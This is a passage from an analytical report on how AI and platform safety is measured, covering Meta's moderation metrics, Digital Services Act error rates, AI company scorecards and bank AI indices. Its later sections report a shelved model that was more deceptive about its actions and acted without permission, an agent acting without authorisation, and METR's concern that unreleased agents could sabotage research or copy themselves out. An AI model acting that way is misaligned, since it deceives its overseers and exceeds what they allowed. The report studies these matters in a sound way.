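The main argument for rates is that they allow a fair comparison between large and small operators. Suppose one operator handles 100 million tasks with 200 incidents, and another handles 1 million similar tasks with 20. Ranking them by number of incidents would make the small operator look safer. But its rate is 20 per million, against 2 for the large one, and at that rate it would cause 2,000 incidents if it took over the large operator's work. Raw counts are also easy to manipulate, since a company can split into two and report half as many incidents for each without preventing any.

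The argument for incident counts is that a falling rate doesn't help the additional people who get hurt. Crisis services, courts and insurers have to deal with the cases that occur, however many safe uses there were. A company also chooses how fast to grow, so it bears some responsibility for the volume as well as the rate. Climate analysts have a similar dispute over emissions per unit of revenue.

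Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear what someone wants to know.

| Question | Figure that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which of two providers is safer for a particular kind of task? | Each provider's incident rate on that kind of task |
| Is a provider getting safer at the same work? | Its incident rate over time, with the mix of tasks held constant |
| How much harm is there to deal with? | The number of incidents, weighted by severity |
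| How bad could a provider's true rate be, given its record? | The upper confidence limit, which is 3/n after a clean record |
| Did using AI reduce harm? | Total harm compared with the baseline |

The remaining disagreement is over whether growth should count against a company, which depends on what would have happened without that growth. In the first example, the 7 million extra tasks caused 35 incidents at the new rate. If people would otherwise have done those tasks at 10 incidents per million, the growth prevented 35 incidents. If no one would have done them, it added 35. Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers assume that someone would have made the trip anyway, which is plausible for many car journeys but harder to defend for chatbots.

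## Automation rates presented as safety indicators

Organisations also use software to look for harm, and some report how much of that work is automated. For example, a social media company uses software to scan posts for scams and threats, and publishes the share that the software caught before anyone complained. Whether a high share is evidence of safety depends on four quantities that are easy to confuse.

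Coverage is how much the organisation checks, such as the share of posts that software or a person looks at. Automation is the share of that checking done by machines. Accuracy depends on how often the checks miss a violation or flag something harmless. The outcome is the harm that remains, such as how often people still see scams. A platform that replaced its moderators with software that approves every post would have 100% coverage and 100% automation but would remove no posts.

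### Meta's proactive rate

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses what it calls the proactive rate as an indicator of how effectively it detects violations. Meta's *Proactive rate* gives the formula:

proactive rate = items Meta found and acted on before users reported them / all items Meta acted on

Suppose people post 1,200 items that break a platform's rules. Software removes 900 of them, and moderators remove another 100 after users report them, so the proactive rate is 90%. The table shows how this rate would change in three other situations.

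| | Software removals | Removals after user reports | Proactive rate | Violating posts left up | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 900 | 100 | 90% | 200 | 0 |
| Reporting becomes harder | 900 | 20 | 98% | 280 | 0 |
| Half of software removals are wrong | 1,800 | 100 | 95% | 200 | 900 |
| Reporting becomes easier | 900 | 200 | 82% | 100 | 0 |

The rate goes up in both situations that make the platform worse and goes down when better reporting helps moderators remove more, because the formula leaves out violations that nobody found and counts wrong removals as successes.

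Volume can raise the rate too. If spammers posted a million copies of the same link and the software removed them all, the rate would rise from 90% to 99.99%, even though the same 200 other violations stayed up. Meta gives a similar example. It also acknowledges that the rate can fall when user reporting improves, and that the rate doesn't reflect missed violations, delays or how many people saw a post before its removal. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Meta complained that people were misinterpreting the measure.

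According to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025), the European Commission said that Facebook and Instagram lacked an easy way for users to flag illegal content. This was an accusation, and it doesn't show that Meta's proactive rate was higher as a result, but a company can raise that rate by neglecting its user reporting tools.

Trends in the rate are also hard to interpret because Meta has changed both how it counts removals and how it finds violations. *Corrections and adjustments* explains that Meta used to count a removal as proactive if its software found the post first, even if users then reported it before Meta acted. Since late 2022, Meta has counted a removal as proactive only if it also acted before any user reported the post. In January 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company began to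 rely more on user reports for less severe violations. That would tend to lower the rate even if the software was no worse at detecting violations.

For example, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Meta's own detection therefore accounted for most removals, and the company removed about 13 million ads only after a report. But the 92% covers only ads that Meta removed, so it doesn't measure how many scam ads Meta missed or how many people lost money.

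### Measuring what people still see

Prevalence is the share of views that go to violating content. If people view posts 10,000 times and seven of those views are of posts that break the rules, prevalence is 0.07%. A platform estimates it by labelling a sample of what people saw, so the estimate includes violations that neither software nor users caught. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) gives this as the reason for choosing the measure. Faster removal also lowers prevalence, because a post that stays up for an hour usually gets fewer views than one that stays up for a week.

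The latest figures include some evidence in favour of automation. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits its use of large language models to close gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events. So prevalence can also change for reasons largely unrelated to moderation.

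The measured prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell by about 30%, but prevalence depends on how people label the sample. On Instagram, the prevalence of the same kind of content rose by about half in late 2025, and Meta attributed this to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. It also said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to help measure prevalence. The fall on Facebook may therefore coincide with a change in method, which makes it harder to know how much of the improvement was real.

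Prevalence also depends on the company's rules. If a company allows a kind of post it used to ban, views of those posts stop counting as violations, even though people see the same content. And because prevalence is a rate, total harm can grow without prevalence rising if people spend more time on the platform.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Prevalence doesn't include harmless posts that a platform removes. The usual measure for those is precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* explains that the company estimates it by having people re-examine a sample of removals. In the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in twelve was a mistake. These figures combine decisions by software and people, so they don't show which made more mistakes.

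The error rate also depends on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts mistakes at about one in ten removals, but at less than one in a thousand pieces of content produced. Both can be true because most posts stay up. With hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter, even one wrong removal per 10,000 posts would mean tens of millions of mistakes.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation. The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms, including these:

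| | Overall accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Recall is the share of violations that the software found. Overall accuracy is the share of all its decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave a post up. Because most posts are harmless, overall accuracy can be almost perfect even when recall is poor. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules. Software with Facebook's precision and recall would find 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly remove about 22 harmless posts. Its decisions would be correct for 99.95% of the posts, which rounds to 100%. Software that removed nothing would be correct for 99.9%.

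The proactive rate could also look excellent. If users reported only five of the 480 missed posts, the rate would be 99%, even though 475 violating posts would still be up.

These error rates are much more informative than an automation rate, but they aren't good enough to rank platforms. The companies calculate the figures themselves, and recall requires an estimate of how much the software missed, so a company that looks harder for its misses may report lower recall. YouTube's recall for user content would mean that its software found 15 of every 10,000 violations, which is so low that YouTube may have calculated it in an unusual way. The rules require figures for all 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram gave them.

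Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with a public EU database in which platforms must record individual moderation decisions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X recorded nearly all its decisions as manual, even though it made them on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. An indicator based on automation could therefore give a platform a very different score depending on which of its disclosures the builder used.

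### Meta's automated risk reviews

Before Meta releases a new feature, it reviews risks such as privacy violations and harm to children. Until 2025, people did almost all of these reviews. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of them. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would list the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but not by default.

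Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But according to the documents, it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises. Katie Harbath, who used to work on public policy at Facebook, thought the company needed more AI to move quickly and maintain quality, as long as people checked the systems.

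In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 of them according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, quotes a memo in which Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance and privacy, said that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". The cuts weaken the argument that automation frees experts to spend more time on difficult cases, but they don't refute it, because the remaining experts may have far fewer routine reviews to do.

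In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) says that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts check its work, but he doesn't say whether they check every decision or only a sample. The system also scans product proposals and code, which could catch risks that a team left out of its questionnaire. He says the goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". He also claims "dramatically better outcomes", but gives no error rates or counts of problems that reached users.

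A rating agency might use the share of launches reviewed as a safety indicator. This share would be close to 100% both before automation, when reviewers had to approve each launch, and afterwards, when nearly every launch gets at least an automated decision. The indicator measures coverage, so it would stay the same whether the AI system was better than the old reviewers or much worse. An indicator that gave points for automation would rise from near zero to as much as 90%.

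The number of reviews would have risen as well. Protti (2025), in *Reflecting on Meta’s $8 Billion Investment in Privacy*, said that Meta had improved the "rigor and speed" of its reviews, then cited an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices reviewed each month. A newer edition of Meta's *Privacy progress update* gives 1,800. The newer figure is 29% higher, but it counts risk reviews, which cover more than privacy, so the two aren't directly comparable. A company that launches more products also needs more reviews, even if it becomes no more careful.

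To find out whether the new reviews are as good, Meta could have experts review a random sample of automated approvals without seeing the AI system's decision. The sample size would matter. If 90% of 1,800 monthly reviews were automated and the experts found no mistakes in a sample of 100, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3% by the rule of three, or about 49 bad approvals a month. Meta would also need to estimate the error rate of its human reviewers, who presumably missed things too.

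### What other coverage figures establish

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company's newer AI systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before. Being able to process posts in more languages matters to people whose posts previously got little attention, but it doesn't establish that the systems work equally well in each language. A system could catch 90% of violating posts in English and 20% in a less common language, and Meta could count both languages as covered.

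The same document gives results from early tests and deployments, and some of them are better evidence of safety. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. That is a real gain, but without the number of attempts that got through, we can't tell whether the system stopped most scams or a tiny fraction. Another system cut user reports of accounts impersonating well-known people by 80%. This is closer to measuring an outcome, although reports can also fall because users give up on reporting.

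The strongest result is for adult sexual solicitation, where AI systems caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and reduced mistakes by over 60%. Improving both is impressive because a system that catches more by flagging more content will usually make more mistakes. Meta did not publish the size of the test or the underlying error rates, and the result covers only one kind of violation.

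### The case for automating safety work

The best argument for automation is that people can't read hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, so without it most posts would go unchecked until someone complained. Software can also act before anyone sees a post and apply a new rule everywhere at once. It can treat identical posts identically, which is hard for human reviewers because they get tired and disagree with each other.

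The consistency of automated moderation has a drawback. A single fault can affect a huge number of decisions, while a tired moderator's mistakes don't spread to the whole platform. Meta said that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of harmless posts it wrongly removed.

Machines are also sometimes better. Meta reports a test in which large language models outperformed both its existing software and its human reviewers at detecting celebrity impersonation. The company says it switches to AI-led enforcement only after a system has consistently beaten the existing ones in tests. If that is true, more automation at Meta should usually mean better moderation. In that case, though, the test results are the evidence of safety, because a company that automated just as much without testing would have the same automation rate. Hospital ratings have a similar problem with software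 for ordering medicines.

Automation reduces the number of people who have to spend their working day looking at child abuse and violence, and this benefit doesn't depend on the software's accuracy. An automation rate is a reasonable indicator of that benefit, but the number of hours moderators spend viewing such material would be a better one, since some people still have to label samples and check the software's decisions.

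## Scorecards of AI companies

Several groups publish safety scorecards of AI companies. Scores on the main ones mostly don't rise with deployment volume, because they don't count users or automated tasks as indicators. But these scorecards let a strong result in one area offset a weak one in another, and they have no settled way to credit a company that decides not to release a model.

### How the AI Safety Index works

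The Future of Life Institute's index for summer 2026 groups its 37 indicators into six domains. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to June 3, 2026, along with survey answers from the companies that responded. They sorted this evidence by indicator and gave it to seven outside experts in AI safety and governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

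The reviewers gave each company a letter grade for each domain they assessed, rather than scoring individual indicators. The institute assigned reviewers domains that matched their expertise, so not every reviewer graded every domain. It converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and so on), averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averaged the domains to get the overall score.

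| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential Safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information Sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall score | 37 | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) |

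Within a domain, reviewers could weight the indicators however they liked. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much of one indicator makes up for another, the way they could for the invented firm's automation and safety. This freedom in weighting lets a reviewer ignore an indicator that a company meets only on paper. For example, the companies with no safety framework got a little credit for signing voluntary commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". The disadvantage, which the institute acknowledges, is that two reviewers can look at the same evidence and grade different things.

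Each domain has the same fixed weight, so a grade point gained on information sharing can offset one lost on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling extremely capable AI. Anthropic came first overall despite a D+ for existential safety. If every reviewer had given it an F there and nothing else had changed, its overall score would have been about 2.4, which is still a C+ and higher than any other company's. A minimum grade for each domain would prevent this, but the institute doesn't use one. It does publish the domain grades next to the overall grade and names existential safety as the industry's weakest area, so readers who look past the overall grade will find the problem.

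Averaging the domains also gives some indicators more influence than others. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four existential safety indicators would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten information sharing indicators would make up 1/60.

### Which indicators depend on having a product

Although the index lets high scores on some indicators offset low scores on others, companies can't earn points by increasing deployment volume. One way to check how much deployment matters is to ask which of the 37 indicators a company could meet if it trained powerful models but had never released one. The institute doesn't sort its indicators this way, so the classification below is this report's own.

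| Domain | Possible without a release | Only for released products | Harder as use grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Information Sharing | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 6 | 2 |

The imaginary company could meet 29 of the indicators. It could test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and invite outsiders to do the same. It could publish a safety framework, fund research, monitor how its own staff use the models and protect whistleblowers. Most of the information-sharing indicators only require a document, a signature or a public position on regulation. The four indicators in Current Harms are benchmarks, which testers could run on an unreleased model if the company gave them access.

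Six indicators require a company to have a product. Four of them cover publishing a deployed model's system prompt (the standing instructions the company gives it), watermarking outputs, protecting users' privacy, and stopping customers from removing safeguards by training the model further. The fifth concerns the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is written for companies that put models on the European market. The sixth is a record of reporting incidents to governments, which a company can't build until it has had incidents.

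The remaining two get harder as use grows. One covers major safety incidents and how the company responded, and the other covers military use.

Some of these choices are debatable. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, usually concern released models. A company might sign the EU code before its first release, or report an incident that happened during internal use. Changing these choices would put the number of indicators that don't need a release between 28 and 31.

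The six product indicators give some credit that only companies with a deployed product can earn, but none of the 37 indicators gives extra points for a tenfold increase in use. A company with a thousand users can publish its system prompt as easily as one with a billion.

Deployment matters more in deciding which companies get graded. The Future of Life Institute mainly chooses companies that have released the most capable models, using a public leaderboard as a guide, and adds some for regional balance. A careful company with no releases would probably not be graded. Growth may also raise scores indirectly, since revenue can pay for safety researchers and outside testers, but nine companies are far too few to separate that effect from their other differences.

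### When heavy use counts against a company

One of the two indicators that get harder with use is biased against companies with more users. This indicator, which the institute added in this edition, covers major safety incidents. It records publicly reported cases of serious actual or potential harm without dividing by the number of users.

Suppose two chatbots each cause one serious, publicly reported case a year per 50 million users. The one with 500 million users would have about ten cases a year. The other, with 5 million users, would have about a 90% chance of none and would look much safer despite having the same rate. Journalists and lawyers probably also pay more attention to well-known products, which would widen the gap.

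The 2026 grades are consistent with some bias of this kind. OpenAI got a C for current harms. Reviewers thought it did well on benchmarks but also cited a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, whose family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. Meta's D- reflects, among other things, a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. A little-known company could have had a similar failure without reviewers hearing about it.

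Still, lesser-known companies could get poor grades. Mistral, a French company, got an F for current harms, largely because of poor benchmark results. xAI also got an F, and reviewers criticised it over reports that people had used its chatbot to generate sexual images of children on a mass scale. It would be odd to excuse that because the chatbot has many users. The indicator also covers how a company responds to incidents, which doesn't depend on its size. Alibaba Cloud got some credit for properly addressing a case in which an AI agent acted without permission.

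Most of the institute's "Current Harms" domain consists of benchmarks and safeguards, although its name suggests a measure of total harm, for which a count is reasonable. The institute says that this focus probably understates the true scope of harm.

### Benchmarks that improve with general capability

A different problem with the benchmarks is that a model may do better on a safety test simply because it is better at tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined dozens of language models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that best captures how the models differ. They then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

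Many safety benchmarks tracked general capability closely. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with it. For calibration (whether a model is as confident as it should be), one common formula gave scores that followed capability closely, while another gave scores that hardly did. More capable models did worse on some tests, such as WMDP, which treats knowledge that could help someone build a weapon as a hazard. The researchers used "safetywashing" to mean presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

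A safety score can rise with deployment even if it contains no measure of use. If a safety benchmark mostly measures capability, a company can raise its score by training a stronger model. Stronger models tend to attract more users, and people trust them with more important work, so exposure and the severity of failures could rise along with the score.

The study's models are long out of date, and its correlations may not hold for current ones. Researchers have also built tests to try to avoid the problem. In 2025, Ren and others published MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest. The Future of Life Institute now uses a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, whose researchers worked on both studies. The institute says the set covers honesty under pressure, calibration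 and refusals.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A medical chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers because it knows more medicine is safer for each patient who asks the same question. But the company's safety work doesn't deserve credit for an improvement that any larger model would have brought. The index's reviewers seem to have been wary of the benchmarks, and described passing them as clearing "basic functionality".

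### The dispute over AI Lab Watch

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company argued that its customers decide how to deploy such models and can add the safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, because a company can't stop people from removing safeguards once they have the weights. But Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have also released open-weight models, and both got a C- for current harms. Open weights also don't prevent Mistral from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy.

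A similar complaint had already led to a more useful discussion in 2024 about the first version of AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman alone. That version's "deployment" category gave credit to companies that kept their most powerful models private or offered them through an API, which lets customers use a model on the company's servers. A company could also get credit for naming a risk assessment result that would make it stop releasing weights. The other criteria were specific safeguards, such as checking customers' identities and acting against those who broke the rules.

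Critics objected that the category effectively penalized open weights. One of them initially disagreed, but concluded after rereading the criteria that they did have a flaw. A company can't consistently check the identity of everyone who uses a model that anyone can download. And for the models of 2024, which posed little risk of catastrophe, such checks might not have been worthwhile. A company that had sensibly decided to wait would score lower than one that had added the checks for no good reason.

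This critic suggested crediting companies that had a credible plan to apply the safeguards once their models became powerful enough to need them. Stein-Perlman largely agreed. He proposed that a company should meet the criterion if it checked customers' identities or showed that it was prepared to start once risk reached a stated threshold that wasn't too high. He hadn't worked out the details because he didn't think the change would affect any company's score at the time.

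The repair would remove much of deployers' advantage, since a company with no customers can still prepare to check future ones. But it would also let companies earn points just by making promises. Participants in the discussion saw this problem, and one argued that promises shouldn't count at all for security, meaning the protection of model weights from theft. A company could instead set up a secure server and let well-funded experts try to break in. This would show some of the company's ability to protect weights before it had a dangerous model, though it wouldn't prove that the whole company was secure.

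In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) announced a replacement he had written from scratch. The new scorecard had no general deployment category. Under the closest equivalent, misuse prevention, companies were expected to "prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse" through their APIs once their models became capable of it. This standard is close to the fix suggested in 2024.

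The new version had seven weighted categories. Anthropic's results from July 2025 show how they combined:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.9 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.5 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 1.4 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.4 |
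| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 2.8 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.8 |

These add up to 27%, the highest score of the seven companies. Almost four fifths of that score came from risk assessment and safety research. Scheming (when an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while working against them) and extreme security together had a third of the weight, but Anthropic could have scored zero on both and lost only one point. Strong categories therefore made up for weak ones at least as much as in the AI Safety Index. But none of the categories rewarded a company for getting more customers.

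Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and that he didn't know of a better design. Another reader asked what a score of 50% or 37% would even mean. On the site, Stein-Perlman called the weights and scores largely judgment calls.

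Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores are of little use for judging the companies today. The Future of Life Institute still uses the site's list of published safety research and adds newer work to it.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit, has a narrower scorecard that rates the safety frameworks many AI companies have published. These frameworks set out the catastrophic risks a company will look for and what it will do if a model becomes dangerous enough. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators in its own domain on frameworks, but its reviewers decide the grades.

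In SaferAI's 2025 ratings of company risk management, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak".

Deployment volume doesn't directly affect a rating based on a company's safety framework. If the company's user base grew a hundredfold and its framework didn't change, its score wouldn't change either. The company would get no points for growth, but the rating also wouldn't reflect that the same commitments now have to protect a hundred times as many people. Frameworks usually base their thresholds on what a model can do, and much less often on how many people use it.

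The larger weakness is that a framework only covers what a company promises to do. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. A rating of the documents can fall when a company rewrites its pledge, but it doesn't measure whether companies keep their pledges.

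SaferAI's fixed weights are easier to check than the AI Safety Index's discretionary ones, because anyone who has the criteria can see how much each one counts. They are also easier to exploit, because a company can work out which missing paragraph would earn the most points and add it without changing how it operates. A panel's discretionary weights make that harder but give companies less guidance on how to improve.

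### Credit for deciding not to release a model

In September 2026, OpenAI made a decision that would be hard to assess with scorecards like these. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a report that the company was scrapping the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns raised by its own researchers. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

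*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but also more deceptive about which actions it had taken and more likely to push ahead without asking for permission. It sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Zeff calls the decision to scrap the model a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

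OpenAI's decision to shelve the model came too late for the summer edition of the AI Safety Index, and it isn't clear where it would count in a later one. None of the 37 indicators covers whether a company has held back a model. The Risk Assessment domain covers each company's current flagship, which a shelved model probably isn't, so even the tests that led to the decision might not count there. Shelving the model kept any incidents it would have caused off OpenAI's record, but this gives OpenAI no advantage over other companies, whose records don't include those incidents either.

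The reviewers could use their discretion to raise OpenAI's grade for existential safety from D+ to C-, which would add about 0.07 to its overall score. That would be enough to turn its C into a C+, because its score of 2.28 is just below the boundary, but it's a small reward for giving up a product launch. SaferAI's rating of OpenAI's framework wouldn't change unless OpenAI also changed the document. The 2025 version of AI Lab Watch might have given credit for testing the model, but it had no category for acting on the result.

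There is a good case for giving cancelled releases more credit than this. Cancelling a release is expensive, so it is much stronger evidence that a company takes its tests seriously than a published promise is. If cancelling earned no credit, a company that released a flawed model and monitored it well could score higher than one that found the flaw and withheld the model.

But an unreleased model isn't necessarily safe. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the model evaluator METR, points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. During that time, an AI agent could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers, and tests run just before release would come too late to catch this. The concern applies in particular to OpenAI, which told the Future of Life Institute that some external testing had finished only after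 a period of broad internal use. To judge the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, a reviewer would need to know whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model and under what restrictions.

Holding models back can also cause harm. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that public release usually looks good unless one focuses narrowly on misuse in the following weeks or months. One reason is that delay can concentrate power among those who already have access. The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it. On that view, a scorecard that gave points for every delay would encourage companies to keep their strongest models to themselves. This is a serious objection to rewarding secrecy, but it's weaker for GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company's own tests found it less honest than the model already on the market.

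Credit for cancelled releases would also be easy to exploit. A company trains many models that it never intends to sell, and it could claim that it shelved some of them for safety. Even a genuine cancellation may only postpone the risk. According to Zeff, OpenAI expects its future models to be even more capable and plans to focus on making them safer. The cancellation's effect on people's safety therefore depends mostly on whether OpenAI fixes the problems before it releases one of those models.

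A scorecard could avoid most of this by giving credit for how a company decides whether to release a model. It could award points for setting the standard before seeing the results, publishing the results of tests the model failed, and restricting internal use afterwards. A company that released a model after it passed the same tests could earn the same points.

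## AI maturity and readiness indices

Maturity and readiness indices openly count adoption, which scorecards of AI companies mostly leave out. They try to measure how far an organisation or a country has got with AI, and many also include indicators of responsible use. Combining adoption and responsible use in one score is reasonable for that purpose, but the total is then weak evidence of responsibility, although some organisations cite it as strong evidence.

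### Why "advanced" tends to mean "widely deployed"

Most maturity models describe how organisations take up a technology, from experiments to pilots, then regular use of a few systems, and finally use in most of their work. The stages are ordered by deployment, so an organisation can only become "advanced" by deploying more.

Suppose two banks each test an AI system that decides on loans. The first bank finds that the system unfairly rejects applicants from some neighbourhoods, and cancels it. The second bank tests less carefully, misses the problem and uses the system nationwide. The second bank moves up the maturity ladder while the first stays at the pilot stage, because the ladder has no stage for testing a system and sensibly deciding against it.

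A maturity scale can favour organisations that deploy AI even if it measures governance. In Deloitte's *Banking on trust* (2026), a bank at the highest of four levels applies its controls consistently across its AI systems, but a bank with no AI in use has nothing to apply them to. A maturity model for hospital records favours deployers in the same way.

Deployment is also easier to see from outside. Evident, a firm that ranks banks on AI, relies entirely on public information and prefers indicators that are "responsive to direct action or investment". Hiring, patents and product launches leave public traces, but quietly dropping a risky project usually doesn't.

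### The Evident AI Index for banks

Evident (2026) assesses 50 of the world's largest banks on more than 70 indicators, grouped into four pillars. The fifth edition came out in October 2026 and kept the weights of the 2025 edition.

| Pillar | Weight | What it covers | Gain that offsets a 10-point fall in Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 45% | AI staff, hiring and training | 2.2 points |
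| Innovation | 30% | Research, patents, investments and partnerships | 3.3 points |
| Leadership | 15% | Executives' public statements, disclosed uses of AI and reported returns | 6.7 points |
| Transparency | 10% | Staff, research and public material on responsible AI | n/a |

The last column assumes that the score is a weighted sum of pillars that each run from 0 to 100. A 10-point fall in Transparency then lowers a bank's overall score by one point, and a 2.2-point rise in Talent offsets it (1 / 0.45). If Transparency fell from 100 to zero, a rise of about 22 points in Talent would offset that too. A bank with a zero for responsible AI and perfect marks on everything else would score 90.

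The Transparency pillar doesn't measure harm either. According to FF News, an early Evident study of responsible AI looked at leadership roles, published principles, collaborations and original research. The current pillar covers similar topics. A bank could score well on all of these while its chatbot gave customers bad advice. The Talent pillar, however, includes staff who manage model risk, so probably somewhat more than a tenth of the score reflects safety work.

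Evident's index doesn't have a pillar for how many people use AI or how many decisions machines make, but most of the score reflects investments that tend to lead to deployment. Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2025) reported in *Here's the 2025 Evident AI Index* that the ten banks with the most AI staff had launched nearly twice as many uses of AI, on average, as the other banks. Capital One, which ranked first for Talent that year, had increased its AI staff by 73%, largely by acquiring Discover. It may have needed those people, but an acquisition doesn't show that a bank uses AI more carefully.

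Deployment affects the score more directly through Leadership, because a bank has to have a use of AI before it can disclose one. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) counted 93 new uses announced by the 50 banks in the second quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the first. The banks disclosed an outcome for 27% of these, or about 25 uses, compared with 41%, or about 26 uses, in the first quarter. All of the growth was therefore in uses announced without a disclosed outcome.

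The 2026 rankings show how little Transparency can matter to a bank's overall rank. CaixaBank rose 24 places on Transparency and three on Innovation, and kept its ranks for Talent and Leadership, but moved up only one place overall. Standard Chartered fell 15 places on Transparency but rose three overall, and Capital One came second overall despite ranking 18th for Transparency. ANZ fell 21 places on Transparency and eight overall, but it also fell on Innovation and Leadership. These are ranks, so they don't show how many points any bank gained or lost.

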